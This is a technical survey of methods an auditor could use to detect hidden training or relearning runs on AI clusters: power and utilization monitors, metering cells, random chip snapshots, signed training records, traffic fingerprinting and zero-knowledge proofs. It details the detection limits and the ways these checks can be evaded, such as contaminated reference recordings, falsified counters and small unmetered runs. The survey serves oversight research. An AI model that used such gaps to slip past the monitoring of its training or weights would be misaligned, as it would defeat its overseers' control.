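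An auditor can check for a silent monitor by deliberately running some training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. In the development recordings, a working monitor flagged every window of known training, while a silent one flagged 0.17% of them.

The monitor can also fail unnoticed if the recordings used to set its threshold contain undeclared training. If training makes up about 5% of those recordings, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. In Kimpson's test, the monitor then missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training windows, so testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with runs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training they want to find.

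Signals also change from day to day. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. A reference built from several days of recordings flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows. A developer that served many models and often changed its software would have to keep adding recordings, and Kimpson did not test how much work that would take.

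Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must establish that the template was made from a real warhead. Here, inspectors must know that the recorded work was the declared work, and all of it.

### Where the limits matter for relearning

The first two studies had their weakest results on deliberately disguised LoRA runs. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised only 43% of these runs in the hardest test, and Gargiulo and Kulp's main detector recognised 48% to 88%. Kimpson did not test disguised LoRA runs.

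Kimpson's results also come from one small model on one accelerator. The example run would train a model more than 400 times as large, split across eight accelerators. It wouldn't necessarily be harder to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari recognised training on several accelerators especially well, because the chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern. But nobody has shown that a detector built only from declared work performs as well on a busy server running large models.

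Permitted training is a bigger difficulty, as it is with facility meters. Kimpson found that when full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings used to build the detector, the monitor no longer flagged any part of a separate full fine-tuning run. It still flagged all of a LoRA run, so the two methods look different. The fine-tuning in that experiment represented contamination, but reference recordings from a developer's research accelerators would legitimately include fine-tuning. An undeclared run of the same kind would then look like declared work.

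The approach therefore works best on accelerators reserved for serving, where no training should be running. Under the split assumed earlier, these account for about half of the example cluster's working time. For the other half, an auditor would need a detector that recognises training and a list of declared runs to compare with the detector's results.

That comparison would improve on the scheduler log, which can't show whether a job trained anything. The auditor could set aside small jobs that only evaluated models or prepared data, and could notice training that didn't go through the scheduler. This would require a detector that can distinguish training from other work. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so left the model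 unchanged.

None of these detectors can identify the model or the training text. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as an advantage because it protects a developer's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart expect such measurements to help little in checking a model's design or data. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used more detailed analysis of an accelerator's power and temperature to work out parts of a model's design, such as its layers. But unlearning and relearning normally leave a model's design unchanged, so even a perfect reading of the design wouldn't show which version the developer had trained.

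Fine-tuning a model on legal documents uses the same sequence of forward passes, backward passes and updates as fine-tuning it on virology papers, so the sequence doesn't reveal which text was used. An auditor who detects 22 minutes of training on eight accelerators can ask the developer to explain it, but needs a record of the weights and data to check the answer.

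## How fine the metering would have to be

An auditor would have to measure the cluster's daily total of 2.4 million accelerator-hours to within about one accelerator-hour to notice the example run. Measuring each server separately makes this much easier, because the run takes up a large share of one server's time. No published study seems to work out how much easier, so the calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

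### Dividing the total into cells

A cell is one piece of hardware over one stretch of time, such as one server for one hour. A server with eight accelerators supplies 8 accelerator-hours in that hour, and the example run uses 3 of them, or 37.5%.

The auditor closes a separate balance for each cell, subtracting the work declared for that server in that hour from the work measured. At 5% false alarms and 5% missed runs, a run still has to equal 3.29 standard deviations of the remainder. The largest tolerable error is therefore

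3 ÷ 3.29 = 0.91 accelerator-hours, or 11% of the cell.

In practice, this setting would swamp the auditor with false alarms. The example cluster has 12,500 servers, which makes 300,000 server-hours a day, and 5% of them is 15,000. To get about one false alarm a day, the auditor has to raise the alarm threshold from 1.645 standard deviations to 4.5. The run then has to equal 4.5 + 1.645 = 6.15 standard deviations, and the largest tolerable error becomes

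3 ÷ 6.15 = 0.49 accelerator-hours, or 6% of the cell.

Checking 300,000 cells instead of one only halves the tolerable error, because large random errors are so much rarer than small ones that raising the threshold moderately removes nearly all the false alarms.

A 22-minute run may also start in one clock hour and finish in the next, which would split its work between two cells. The auditor can avoid this by starting a new one-hour window every half hour, so that at least one window contains the whole run. That doubles the number of cells, but the tolerable error is still about 6%.

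The table shows the smallest run an auditor could detect at different cell sizes, if the error in each cell's remainder were 5% of the cell.

| Cell | Accelerator-hours in the cell | Cells a day | False alarms allowed | Detection limit in accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster for 30 days | 72 million | – | In 5% of months | 12 million |
| Whole cluster for a day | 2.4 million | 1 | On 5% of days | 390,000 |
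| One server for an hour | 8 | 300,000 | One a day | 2.5 |
| One accelerator for five seconds | 0.0014 | 1.7 billion | One a day | 0.0005 |

The server-hour is the first cell in the table small enough to reveal the example run. Five-second cells lower the limit to about 2 seconds of one accelerator's time, much finer than the auditor needs.

Some operators already keep readings this fine. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes the supercomputer Polaris, which logs each accelerator's utilization and memory use every five seconds. The scheduler separately records which servers each job ran on. Both sets of records are stored permanently, so an auditor could match each reading to a job.

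### Whether a 6% error is realistic

Manufacturers' specifications don't show whether existing sensors are accurate enough. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of 5% for power readings, but only for two old chip generations, Fermi and Kepler. It gives no accuracy figure for the A100's on-chip energy counter.

The best evidence from a large machine comes from Summit, a 4,626-server supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) compared the sum of the servers' power readings with readings from meters on the switchboards that supplied them. The two differed by 11% on average, nearly twice the tolerable error.

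But the two sets of readings rose and fell together, and the gap between them stayed close to its average. An auditor could measure a steady gap once and subtract it, which might leave an error well below 6%. The gap varied somewhat between switchboards, so the auditor would have to calibrate different parts of the cluster separately.

The 6% also has to cover any error in the auditor's estimate of how much computing the declared job should have done in that hour. The daily variation of 1% to 2% in the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training would fit within it. The time lost to a restart could easily exceed it, because ten minutes of stalled training is 17% of an hour. The auditor would therefore need to know when each job stalled, and the developer would have to declare what each server was doing hour by hour. A declaration for a whole training run, like those the EU asks for, has no hourly figures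 to compare with a single server's output.

Unusual events would also cause false alarms. An alarm threshold of 4.5 standard deviations gives one false alarm in 300,000 cells only if the errors follow a normal distribution that far from the average. If one server-hour in 10,000 contained a broken sensor or a job that crashed in an unexpected way, the example cluster would have 30 false alarms a day, however precise its meters were in ordinary use.

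Small cells also make energy readings more useful. With the most knowledge and the strongest assumptions about hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues' bound allowed undeclared computing of up to 5.9% of an accelerator's capacity. For eight accelerators over an hour, that is 0.47 accelerator-hours at peak speed. The example run needs about 1.2, so it would exceed the bound. If the auditor knew only the energy per operation of the declared work, the bound would be 2.7 and the run would fit well within it. Both figures assume that H100s behave like the A100s that Kimpson and colleagues tested, and that the auditor has a reading for each accelerator.

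Separate readings may be hard to get from meters the developer can't tamper with. In their study of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues expect such meters to be at the input to a rack or a whole facility, and to take about ten readings a second. For a rack with four servers, the example run would be 9% of a rack-hour. With only 75,000 rack-hours a day, the alarm threshold could be slightly lower, but the tolerable error would still fall to 1.6%.

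### When a run is spread out

Other runs of 3 accelerator-hours use more servers for a shorter time, or run slowly because they share a server or wait for data. The next table shows how these differences change a run's share of each cell. The last column gives the largest error at which an auditor could still detect the run by adding up the server-hours it used, assuming the errors in those server-hours are independent.

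| How the run uses 3 accelerator-hours | Share of each server-hour | Share of each five-second cell | Tolerable error per server-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 accelerators for 22 minutes | 37.5% | 100% | 6.1% |
| 64 accelerators on eight servers for 3 minutes | 4.7% | 100% | 2.2% |
| 8 accelerators at an eighth of the speed for 3 hours | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Five-second cells are more reliable than server-hours when a run uses many accelerators, because each accelerator is fully occupied while it takes part. Their advantage is smaller for a slow run, which the auditor has to find by adding up readings over time.

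Nuclear inspectors have studied how far subdivision can help in general. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, consider a plant that closes several balances a year instead of one. They ask which test gives the highest chance of detection if a loss of a given size occurs in whatever pattern is hardest to detect. Their answer, which builds on Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, is to ignore the intermediate balances and test only the overall one. The chance of detection is then

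Φ(loss ÷ standard deviation of the overall balance − 1.645),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. For the example run and the daily balance's standard deviation of 27,900 accelerator-hours, the formula gives the 5.001% found earlier, barely above the rate of false alarms.

On this view, more frequent balances mainly help inspectors find a loss sooner. This seems to contradict the cell calculation because the two make different assumptions about how a loss can be spread. If all the balances have equal and independent errors, a loss is hardest to detect when it is split equally among them. Plutonium in solution can leave a plant a few grams at a time. Spreading the example run evenly over a day would mean using 0.04 seconds of one accelerator's time in each of the day's 300,000 server-hours.

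No practical training run could work like that. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, so just holding them requires at least two H100s. Each training step also has to finish before the next one starts. A run therefore has to be concentrated to some degree, which is why small cells can reveal it.

For losses that continue over several periods, Avenhaus and colleagues also examine cumulative-sum tests. In the usual form, the inspector keeps a running score for each plant, or here for each server:

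new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + remainder − allowance).

The allowance pulls the score back towards zero when the remainders are only random error, while a series of positive remainders makes it grow. With an allowance of 0.5, a server with one unexplained accelerator-hour in each of three successive hours would reach a score of 1.5, even if no single hour was unusual enough for an alarm. Avenhaus and colleagues found that no test was best in all circumstances, and they warn against using all the tests at once because the number of false alarms would become unmanageable.

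### What fine readings would cost

The ordinary counters produce little data. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second without measurably slowing the accelerator. At 4 bytes a reading, the example cluster would produce

9 × 86,400 seconds × 100,000 accelerators × 4 bytes = 0.31 terabytes a day.

Summit shows that collecting and keeping such data is practical. Its servers sent 460,000 readings a second, and a year of readings took up 8.5 terabytes after compression. Shin and colleagues found no effect on users' jobs, because the readings travelled over a separate management network.

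A current probe on every accelerator would produce far more data. Kimpson took 199,808 two-byte samples a second. At that rate, the example cluster would produce about 3.5 petabytes a day, or 40 gigabytes a second. The table compares the options.

| What the auditor collects from each accelerator | Terabytes a day for the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Three counters every five seconds, as on Polaris | 0.02 |
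| 25 numbers summarising each five seconds of current | 0.17 |
| Nine counters every second | 0.31 |
| 25 numbers every second, from overlapping windows | 0.86 |
| Raw current, 199,808 samples a second | 3,450 |

The second and fourth rows are possible because Kimpson's detector reduces each window of raw current to 25 numbers that describe how the current varies at different frequencies. A small computer beside the probe could calculate these numbers and discard the raw current, which would cut the data volume at least 4,000-fold. The auditor might keep raw current only from the minute around each alarm, or 24 megabytes per alarm.

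However, filtering on site means the auditor can't apply a better detector developed later, because the raw recordings no longer exist. Keeping a random sample of the raw data would partly solve this, but it would probably not include a particular 22-minute run.

Software could also collect much more detailed readings from the accelerators themselves, but this would make their work much slower. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method that uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for analysing programs in detail. It added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours, which a developer couldn't accept on accelerators in everyday use.

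The number of probes may be a bigger obstacle than the data. The example cluster would need one for each of its 100,000 accelerators, and someone would have to install, calibrate and protect them all. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an auditor to need site access, regulations and tamper-resistant equipment.

### False alarms across a whole cluster

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one accelerator can be unmanageable for a cluster. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would raise

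100,000 ÷ 8.8 = 11,400 false alarms an hour.

If each alarm took five minutes to resolve, nearly 950 people would have to be working on alarms at any time. The true number could be much higher or lower, because this estimate is based on a single alarm on one accelerator that was idle for most of the test.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation, because the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. Investigating alarms is sensible when they are rare, but with 11,400 an hour, an auditor would have to dismiss almost all of them automatically.

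Requiring several flags in a row could help a great deal. Rahman and Tajdari's detector has a 3.06% false-positive rate, which would give the auditor 8.8 million false flags a day if nothing on the example cluster was training. Suppose the auditor acts only on six flags in a row from one accelerator, or three minutes of apparent training. If the flags are independent, the chance of six in a row by accident is 0.0306⁶, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The cluster would then have about one false alarm every four days, and the example run would still last long enough to raise an alarm.

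Assuming that errors are independent favors the auditor. If they all came from permitted jobs that constantly look like training, about 3,060 accelerators would trigger alarms continuously, no matter how many flags in a row the auditor required. Real errors probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully persistent.

The auditor could also require simultaneous alarms from several accelerators on one server, which the example run should produce. At Kimpson's rate, an accelerator starts a false alarm in about one minute out of 530. If these errors were independent, four of a server's eight accelerators would start false alarms in the same minute about once in two months across the whole cluster. But accelerators on one server often work on the same job, so their false alarms may coincide more often than that.

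If one kind of permitted work keeps causing false alarms, the auditor can examine it once and add it to the reference recordings. This works only if the auditor can confirm what the job is. Otherwise, the new reference might hide later prohibited runs.

### Inspecting accelerators at random

An auditor could examine a few accelerators at random instead of monitoring all of them all the time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-developed scheme of this kind, for enforcing rules on large training runs.

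Each accelerator's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's own storage, and record a secure hash of the copy. The firmware would have to take these snapshots at random times so that nobody could predict them.

The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a transcript that leads to the weights the hash was computed from. The inspectors could then repeat part of the training on a trusted cluster to check that the transcript is real.

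A chip provides evidence only if it took part in the run and took a snapshot during it. Shavit combines these two chances in a formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

chips = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × M ÷ T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of finding at least one chip with evidence | 90% |
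| H | Size of the training run | From 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹, an H100 at peak speed |
| T | Length of the run in days | – |
| C | Number of chips the developer owns | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |

The fraction H ÷ (a × T × C) is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. A month-long run of about 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3.8% of 100,000 chips. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year, or about two a day, would be enough to catch such a run.

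The scheme was meant for roughly this scale. Shavit estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would let inspectors look for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more among 10 million future chips worldwide. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the IAEA's 280 or so inspectors in 2021. Shavit says the scheme doesn't cover small training runs, and acknowledges that fine-tuning a large model could cause substantial harm.

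The example run would usually leave nothing to find. At 0.1 snapshots a day, 3 accelerator-hours would produce a snapshot only about 1.2% of the time. To see how much more sampling the auditor would need, suppose that each sample examines a random accelerator at a random moment. The chance that it catches the run is 3 in 2.4 million. For a 95% chance of catching the run at least once, the auditor needs

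ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 3 ÷ 2,400,000) = 2.4 million samples a day.

That is one snapshot per accelerator per hour, 240 times as many as Shavit assumes. The run would then produce three snapshots on average, but because their timing is random, it would still produce none 5% of the time.

At 32 bytes each, a day's hashes would take up only 77 megabytes. But each snapshot pauses an accelerator, and when thousands of accelerators train in step, the others have to wait for it. Reading an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes at least 24 milliseconds. If all 100,000 accelerators were working on one training run and the cluster averaged 28 snapshots a second, at least one accelerator would be paused about half the time. The firmware could reduce the delay by pausing all the accelerators together, but it would then be more likely to miss a 22-minute run, because it would sample all eight of the run's accelerators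 at the same moments.

Reading the hashes is also much harder than in Shavit's scheme, because only the eight accelerators that did the run could hold evidence of it. Inspectors would have to examine nearly all 100,000 accelerators. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, checking every accelerator annually would take 100 inspectors for this cluster alone. Shavit also considers having chips send signed hashes to a trusted server, which would avoid most of the visits. Some inspections would still be necessary, because a well-resourced owner with physical access might defeat the chip's protections.

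Snapshots have an important advantage over cells, because their chance of catching a run depends mainly on the run's total accelerator time. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time can't lower the chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5% in the cases Shavit examined. A snapshot also identifies the weights in use, which power and utilization readings can't do.

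### The case for open telemetry standards

Both the cells and the detectors depend on readings that mean the same thing on every cluster, which at present they often don't. Two counters for how busy a chip is can differ by more than a factor of two, and the accuracy of some other counters is unknown.

An open standard could specify what each counter measures, how accurate it has to be and how operators should link it to a job. It should also cover timing. On Summit, the system timestamped each reading only when it reached a central collection point, 2.5 seconds late on average and 5 seconds late at most. That delay could put a reading in the wrong five-second cell, though it makes no difference to a server-hour.

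Researchers would benefit too. Gargiulo and Kulp made their work public, so Kimpson could test detectors trained on their recordings against new recordings, and the detectors misclassified some workloads. Larger collections of recordings would show how often such errors occur on busy clusters with many models. Publicly funded clusters could be a good place to start, since they run large jobs and may be freer than companies to publish what each job was.

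The ordinary counters would add little cost, because operators already collect many of them. Confidentiality is a more serious objection, and it grows as the readings get finer. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters contain no weights, data or code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. Reducing the current to 25 numbers on site should remove much of this detail, although nobody seems to have measured how much a determined analyst could still recover. The developer would also have to trust that the auditor's equipment did nothing else.

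The most basic objection is still that a developer can falsify its own counters. A common format wouldn't prevent this, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better detector wouldn't either. Monfared and colleagues try to infer activity from computation timing and memory use, without relying on the manufacturer's counters, but they propose this as a complement to future accountability systems.

Nuclear accounting treats measurement error and falsification as separate problems. In their tests, Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the plant operator's figures are honest, and inspectors verify them by other means. A telemetry standard for compute could similarly reduce the error in honest records and give an auditor something definite to verify, for example by comparing a few servers' counters with the auditor's own probes.

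## Recording what each run did

Metering can show that eight accelerators trained a model for 22 minutes, but not whether the run restored the removed knowledge or was one of the developer's many ordinary fine-tuning runs. To find out, the auditor needs to know which weights the run started from, what text it used and which weights it produced.

A record can identify weights and data by their hashes without containing either. The difficulty is making sure that the records are true and include every run.

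### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe how a developer could prove which data produced a model. As in Shavit's scheme of random snapshots, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run, with its data, code and regular checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would be the simplest check, but for a large model it would take as much compute as the original training, so they look for tests that need less.

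The first safeguard makes it hard to invent a false transcript that fits the finished model. The developer has to calculate both the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the data would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't finish a run and then look for a more innocuous dataset to match its checkpoints.

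The main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage,

where loss is a measure of the model's prediction errors. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 and the loss on a passage is 2.8, the memorisation is 0.2. It should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that passage. The auditor tests 1% of the data between each pair of checkpoints and retrains only the segments that look suspicious. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, the tests would take 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining.

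This works well for finding declared data that the developer left out. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for text it doesn't have. An addition may still make the weights change more than expected. In one experiment, adding 5% of extra data from a different source to a segment of 492 million tokens, or about 25 million tokens, caused a visible jump. The example run's 10 million tokens would be 2% of such a segment, and the relearning run by Ataee and Triantafillou would be 0.03%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights, and a relearning run could well involve both.

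The auditor can check every step of a declared unlearning run without the shortcuts, because repeating a run of 3 accelerator-hours costs about ten dollars. That would confirm what the declared run did, but it wouldn't reveal a separate run for which the developer provided no transcript.

### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) closes much of the gap around added data with software that writes a signed entry each time training updates the weights. The entry contains a hash of the data and compact summaries of the weights and the optimizer's internal state, before and after the update. The state after one update has to match the state before the next, so an extra update between them leaves a break in the record. The software also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared calculation turns one state into the next.

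The software summarises the weights quickly by multiplying each block by a fixed set of random numbers and hashing the result. An auditor can use the summary to match a finished model to its record. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the check still detected weights that the researchers had adjusted to keep the summary the same.

On a model with 2 billion parameters, the record added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use, with 1% of updates repeated. That sampling rate suits long runs better than short ones. If n updates are false and each has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of repeating at least one is

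1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one false update is 95% when there are 300 of them, but 47% when there are 63, the number of steps in Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning run. An auditor of a certified model could require the software to repeat every update. This would roughly double the compute of a fine-tuning run, which is practical when the run takes 3 accelerator-hours.

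The record can rule out undeclared updates to the model it covers, which a proof of training data can't do. It can't show that nobody trained another copy without the software. It also depends on a signing program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with full control of its machines. They designed the system mainly to help researchers trust each other's published results.

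### Why the same run gives different weights

Repeating a declared run with the same code and data usually produces slightly different weights, even if the developer declared the run honestly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator splits a long sum between many units and may add their results in whatever order they finish, which can change from one run to the next.

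Weights that differ only in the last digit have unrelated hashes. If an auditor repeats the run and the weights don't match exactly, the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the difference came from rounding or from different training data.

Developers can fix the order of the additions, but the accelerators may then have to wait for each other. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for the attention step, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling methods make the deterministic backward pass through attention up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only part of training, so the effect on a whole run is smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic programs for training and serving that give bit-for-bit identical results "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted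 them for its own debugging, which suggests that some developers would accept determinism even if no regulator required it.

Repeating a run exactly is even harder on different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this across three types of NVIDIA chip by calculating at higher precision and sharing the rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model had 117 million parameters.

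An auditor can also accept small differences between the original run and a repeat of it. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) run the declared training on several kinds of accelerator beforehand and measure how much the updates to the weights vary. The auditor later repeats randomly chosen parts of the real run and rejects the result only if the difference is outside the normal range. The developer has to publish hashes of its checkpoints before learning which parts the auditor will choose.

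The method works with LoRA, and in tests with fixed settings it wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. It caught every test case in which the company doing the training skipped data, lowered the precision or altered the data. The checks added 14.3% to the compute. The company can save storage by keeping a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps, but the auditor then has to repeat up to 2,000 steps to check one interval. A short unlearning run might fit into a single interval.

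A successful repetition shows that the declared work could have produced the recorded weights. To rule out other explanations, Baker and colleagues add constraints, such as a random data order and code with the usual structure of a training program. They also warn that a developer might present pieces of different runs as one continuous run, so they recommend tests that take little compute on every segment, including those not repeated. These checks confirm declared runs but give no information about undeclared ones.

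### Recording traffic in and out of a cluster

An auditor could record everything that enters and leaves the data centre instead of relying on the developer to list its runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on each cable to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The developer keeps the original data.

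The auditor can later pick any hash and ask the developer to explain it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gave two users answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The developer sends both questions to a secure verification cluster, which reruns the declared model and checks that the answers reproduce the hash.

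Storing a data centre's outgoing traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators answering users at full speed would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false reporting in 0.1% of records. A single relearning run would be a much smaller share. Copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 gigabytes, or 0.004% of the 3.5 petabytes that their cluster could send in a day. An auditor would need about 74,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of sampling part of that copy. Requiring the developer to declare every large transfer separately would be more practical.

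If the new weights stay in the data centre and the small amount of training text is already there, the run might leave no direct trace in this record. Cankaya and colleagues say their device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, not to prevent the work itself. They argue that an auditor who checks enough records can gain confidence that the developer had no time or spare accelerators for hidden work. This again means reconciling declared compute with total compute, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators will always have the 3 accelerator-hours that a small run needs.

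Recording outside traffic can therefore confirm declared work and may expose a model being sent out of the building, but it can't rule out a short run inside. Recording devices between servers might also help, because a server usually has to load a model's weights from storage and save the new ones. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe those devices separately. Nobody has yet built the device for outside traffic, but they expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months.

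### Signed receipts from secure chips

The sealed second processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues would sit between each accelerator and everything else, so it could observe all the data and instructions that pass through. They suggest that it sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording which data went in, how the accelerator processed it and what came out. Other sealed processors could combine these receipts. For an unlearning run on eight accelerators, the combined receipt might show that the certified weights were produced from the original weights, and with what data and how much compute.

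Receipts could also help show what the developer did not do. If every accelerator in a data centre has a sealed processor, the receipts should cover the data centre's full capacity, including idle time. To rule out another large run, the developer would only have to show that the receipts leave too little capacity unaccounted for. A regulator looking for relearning runs would instead check whether any receipt lists the certified weights as an input to training. This check doesn't depend on accurate measurements of utilization, so a 22-minute run would be as visible as a three-month one.

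Receipts come closest of the records described here to ruling out an undeclared relearning run if coverage is complete, but eight accelerators without sealed processors would be enough for the example run. The receipts would also have to track the weights through every step, since a developer may merge or convert a model before training it further. Petrie and colleagues mention a related open problem: how to account for earlier computation that enters a run as supposed training data.

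The hardware doesn't exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues report no measurements of its overhead. They expect early versions to compromise on security and to need occasional physical inspections, because an untested seal can't be fully trusted.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. A developer could in principle prove that it trained a model as declared while keeping the weights and training text secret.

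*VeriLoRA* (2025) addresses a case close to a short fine-tuning run. It proves one LoRA step at a time, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that proving each step takes about 250 seconds on an A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 500 steps of an unlearning run by Ataee and Triantafillou would take 35 hours, or roughly 50 to 70 times as much accelerator time as the run itself, which used a smaller model. That is a lot of computation for everyday training but reasonable for a single run that a regulator cares about.

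*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data. A correct proof about a file with an unknown hash would not show what data the developer trained on. For the proof to be informative, the regulator would first have to inspect the file or have someone it trusts do so.

Proving every training step is impractical for the largest models. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples. The developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before training, then hashes of intermediate results during it. The auditor later picks a step and asks for proofs of randomly chosen numbers in it. If the auditor checks 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of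 the numbers in that step is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs, mostly to make the training deterministic, and that a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months. That seems optimistic, because they list thirteen open problems and say that nobody has demonstrated a proof of the backward pass for even a million parameters. (They apparently mean a proof for the rounded arithmetic that accelerators use, since *VeriLoRA* replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic.) The design covers only the original training of models that use all their weights for every token.

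It also relies on a device that records traffic between servers, so that the developer can't make up a run that never happened. The device doesn't record traffic inside a server, so the example run, which fits on one server, would lack this independent evidence. As with the other proofs, a valid one confirms a declared run but doesn't reveal undeclared runs, which have no proof.

### From the certified weights to the served ones

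An auditor could track only the certified model, not the cluster's other work. At certification, the auditor tests the model and records the hash of its weights. Each time the developer changes the model, it logs the hashes from before and after, along with evidence of the change, such as a record like Liu and Sharma's. The last hash in the log should match the model that customers are using.

The hashes have to cover everything that affects the model's answers, including any weights added with LoRA. Developers often convert weights to a lower precision before serving a model, which changes every hash even though nobody has trained anything. The conversion would need its own entry, and the auditor could repeat it exactly because the calculation is short and simple.

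A customer or auditor who sees only a model's text can't hash the weights that produced it. *Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that could link an answer to particular weights: trusted hardware, repetition by another party, statistical traces of the computation, and cryptographic proof. Only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check that link later without having the weights or trusting a machine. Earlier systems needed up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, so for now a developer could prove only a sample of its answers.

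Repeating the model's work takes much less computation. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor runs the same question through a trusted copy of the model and compares the results, allowing for rounding. When the method compared randomly chosen outputs of about 300 tokens, one from the original model and one from a version with weights rounded to 4 bits, it scored the rounded version as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. Anyone can already use this check on open models, but an auditor would need access to the certified weights to check a closed one.

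A model that has relearned the removed subject might answer most questions almost exactly like the certified one, so the auditor should include questions about that subject and, where possible, compare the two models' internal calculations. If the relearned model gives 1% of the answers, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cautions that matching internal calculations show only that the certified model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Someone could produce an answer by other means and then run it through the certified model to get matching values. The auditor also has to check that the model would have chosen those words, for example by fixing the random numbers it uses to choose them.

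*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a cryptographic check that needs less computation. The server provides a record of the calculation behind an answer. The client follows random paths through the record, looking up the correct weights at each point and checking that the numbers agree. To pass off a false answer, the server would need a record in which many such paths still looked right, and the attacks tested in the paper failed to produce one.

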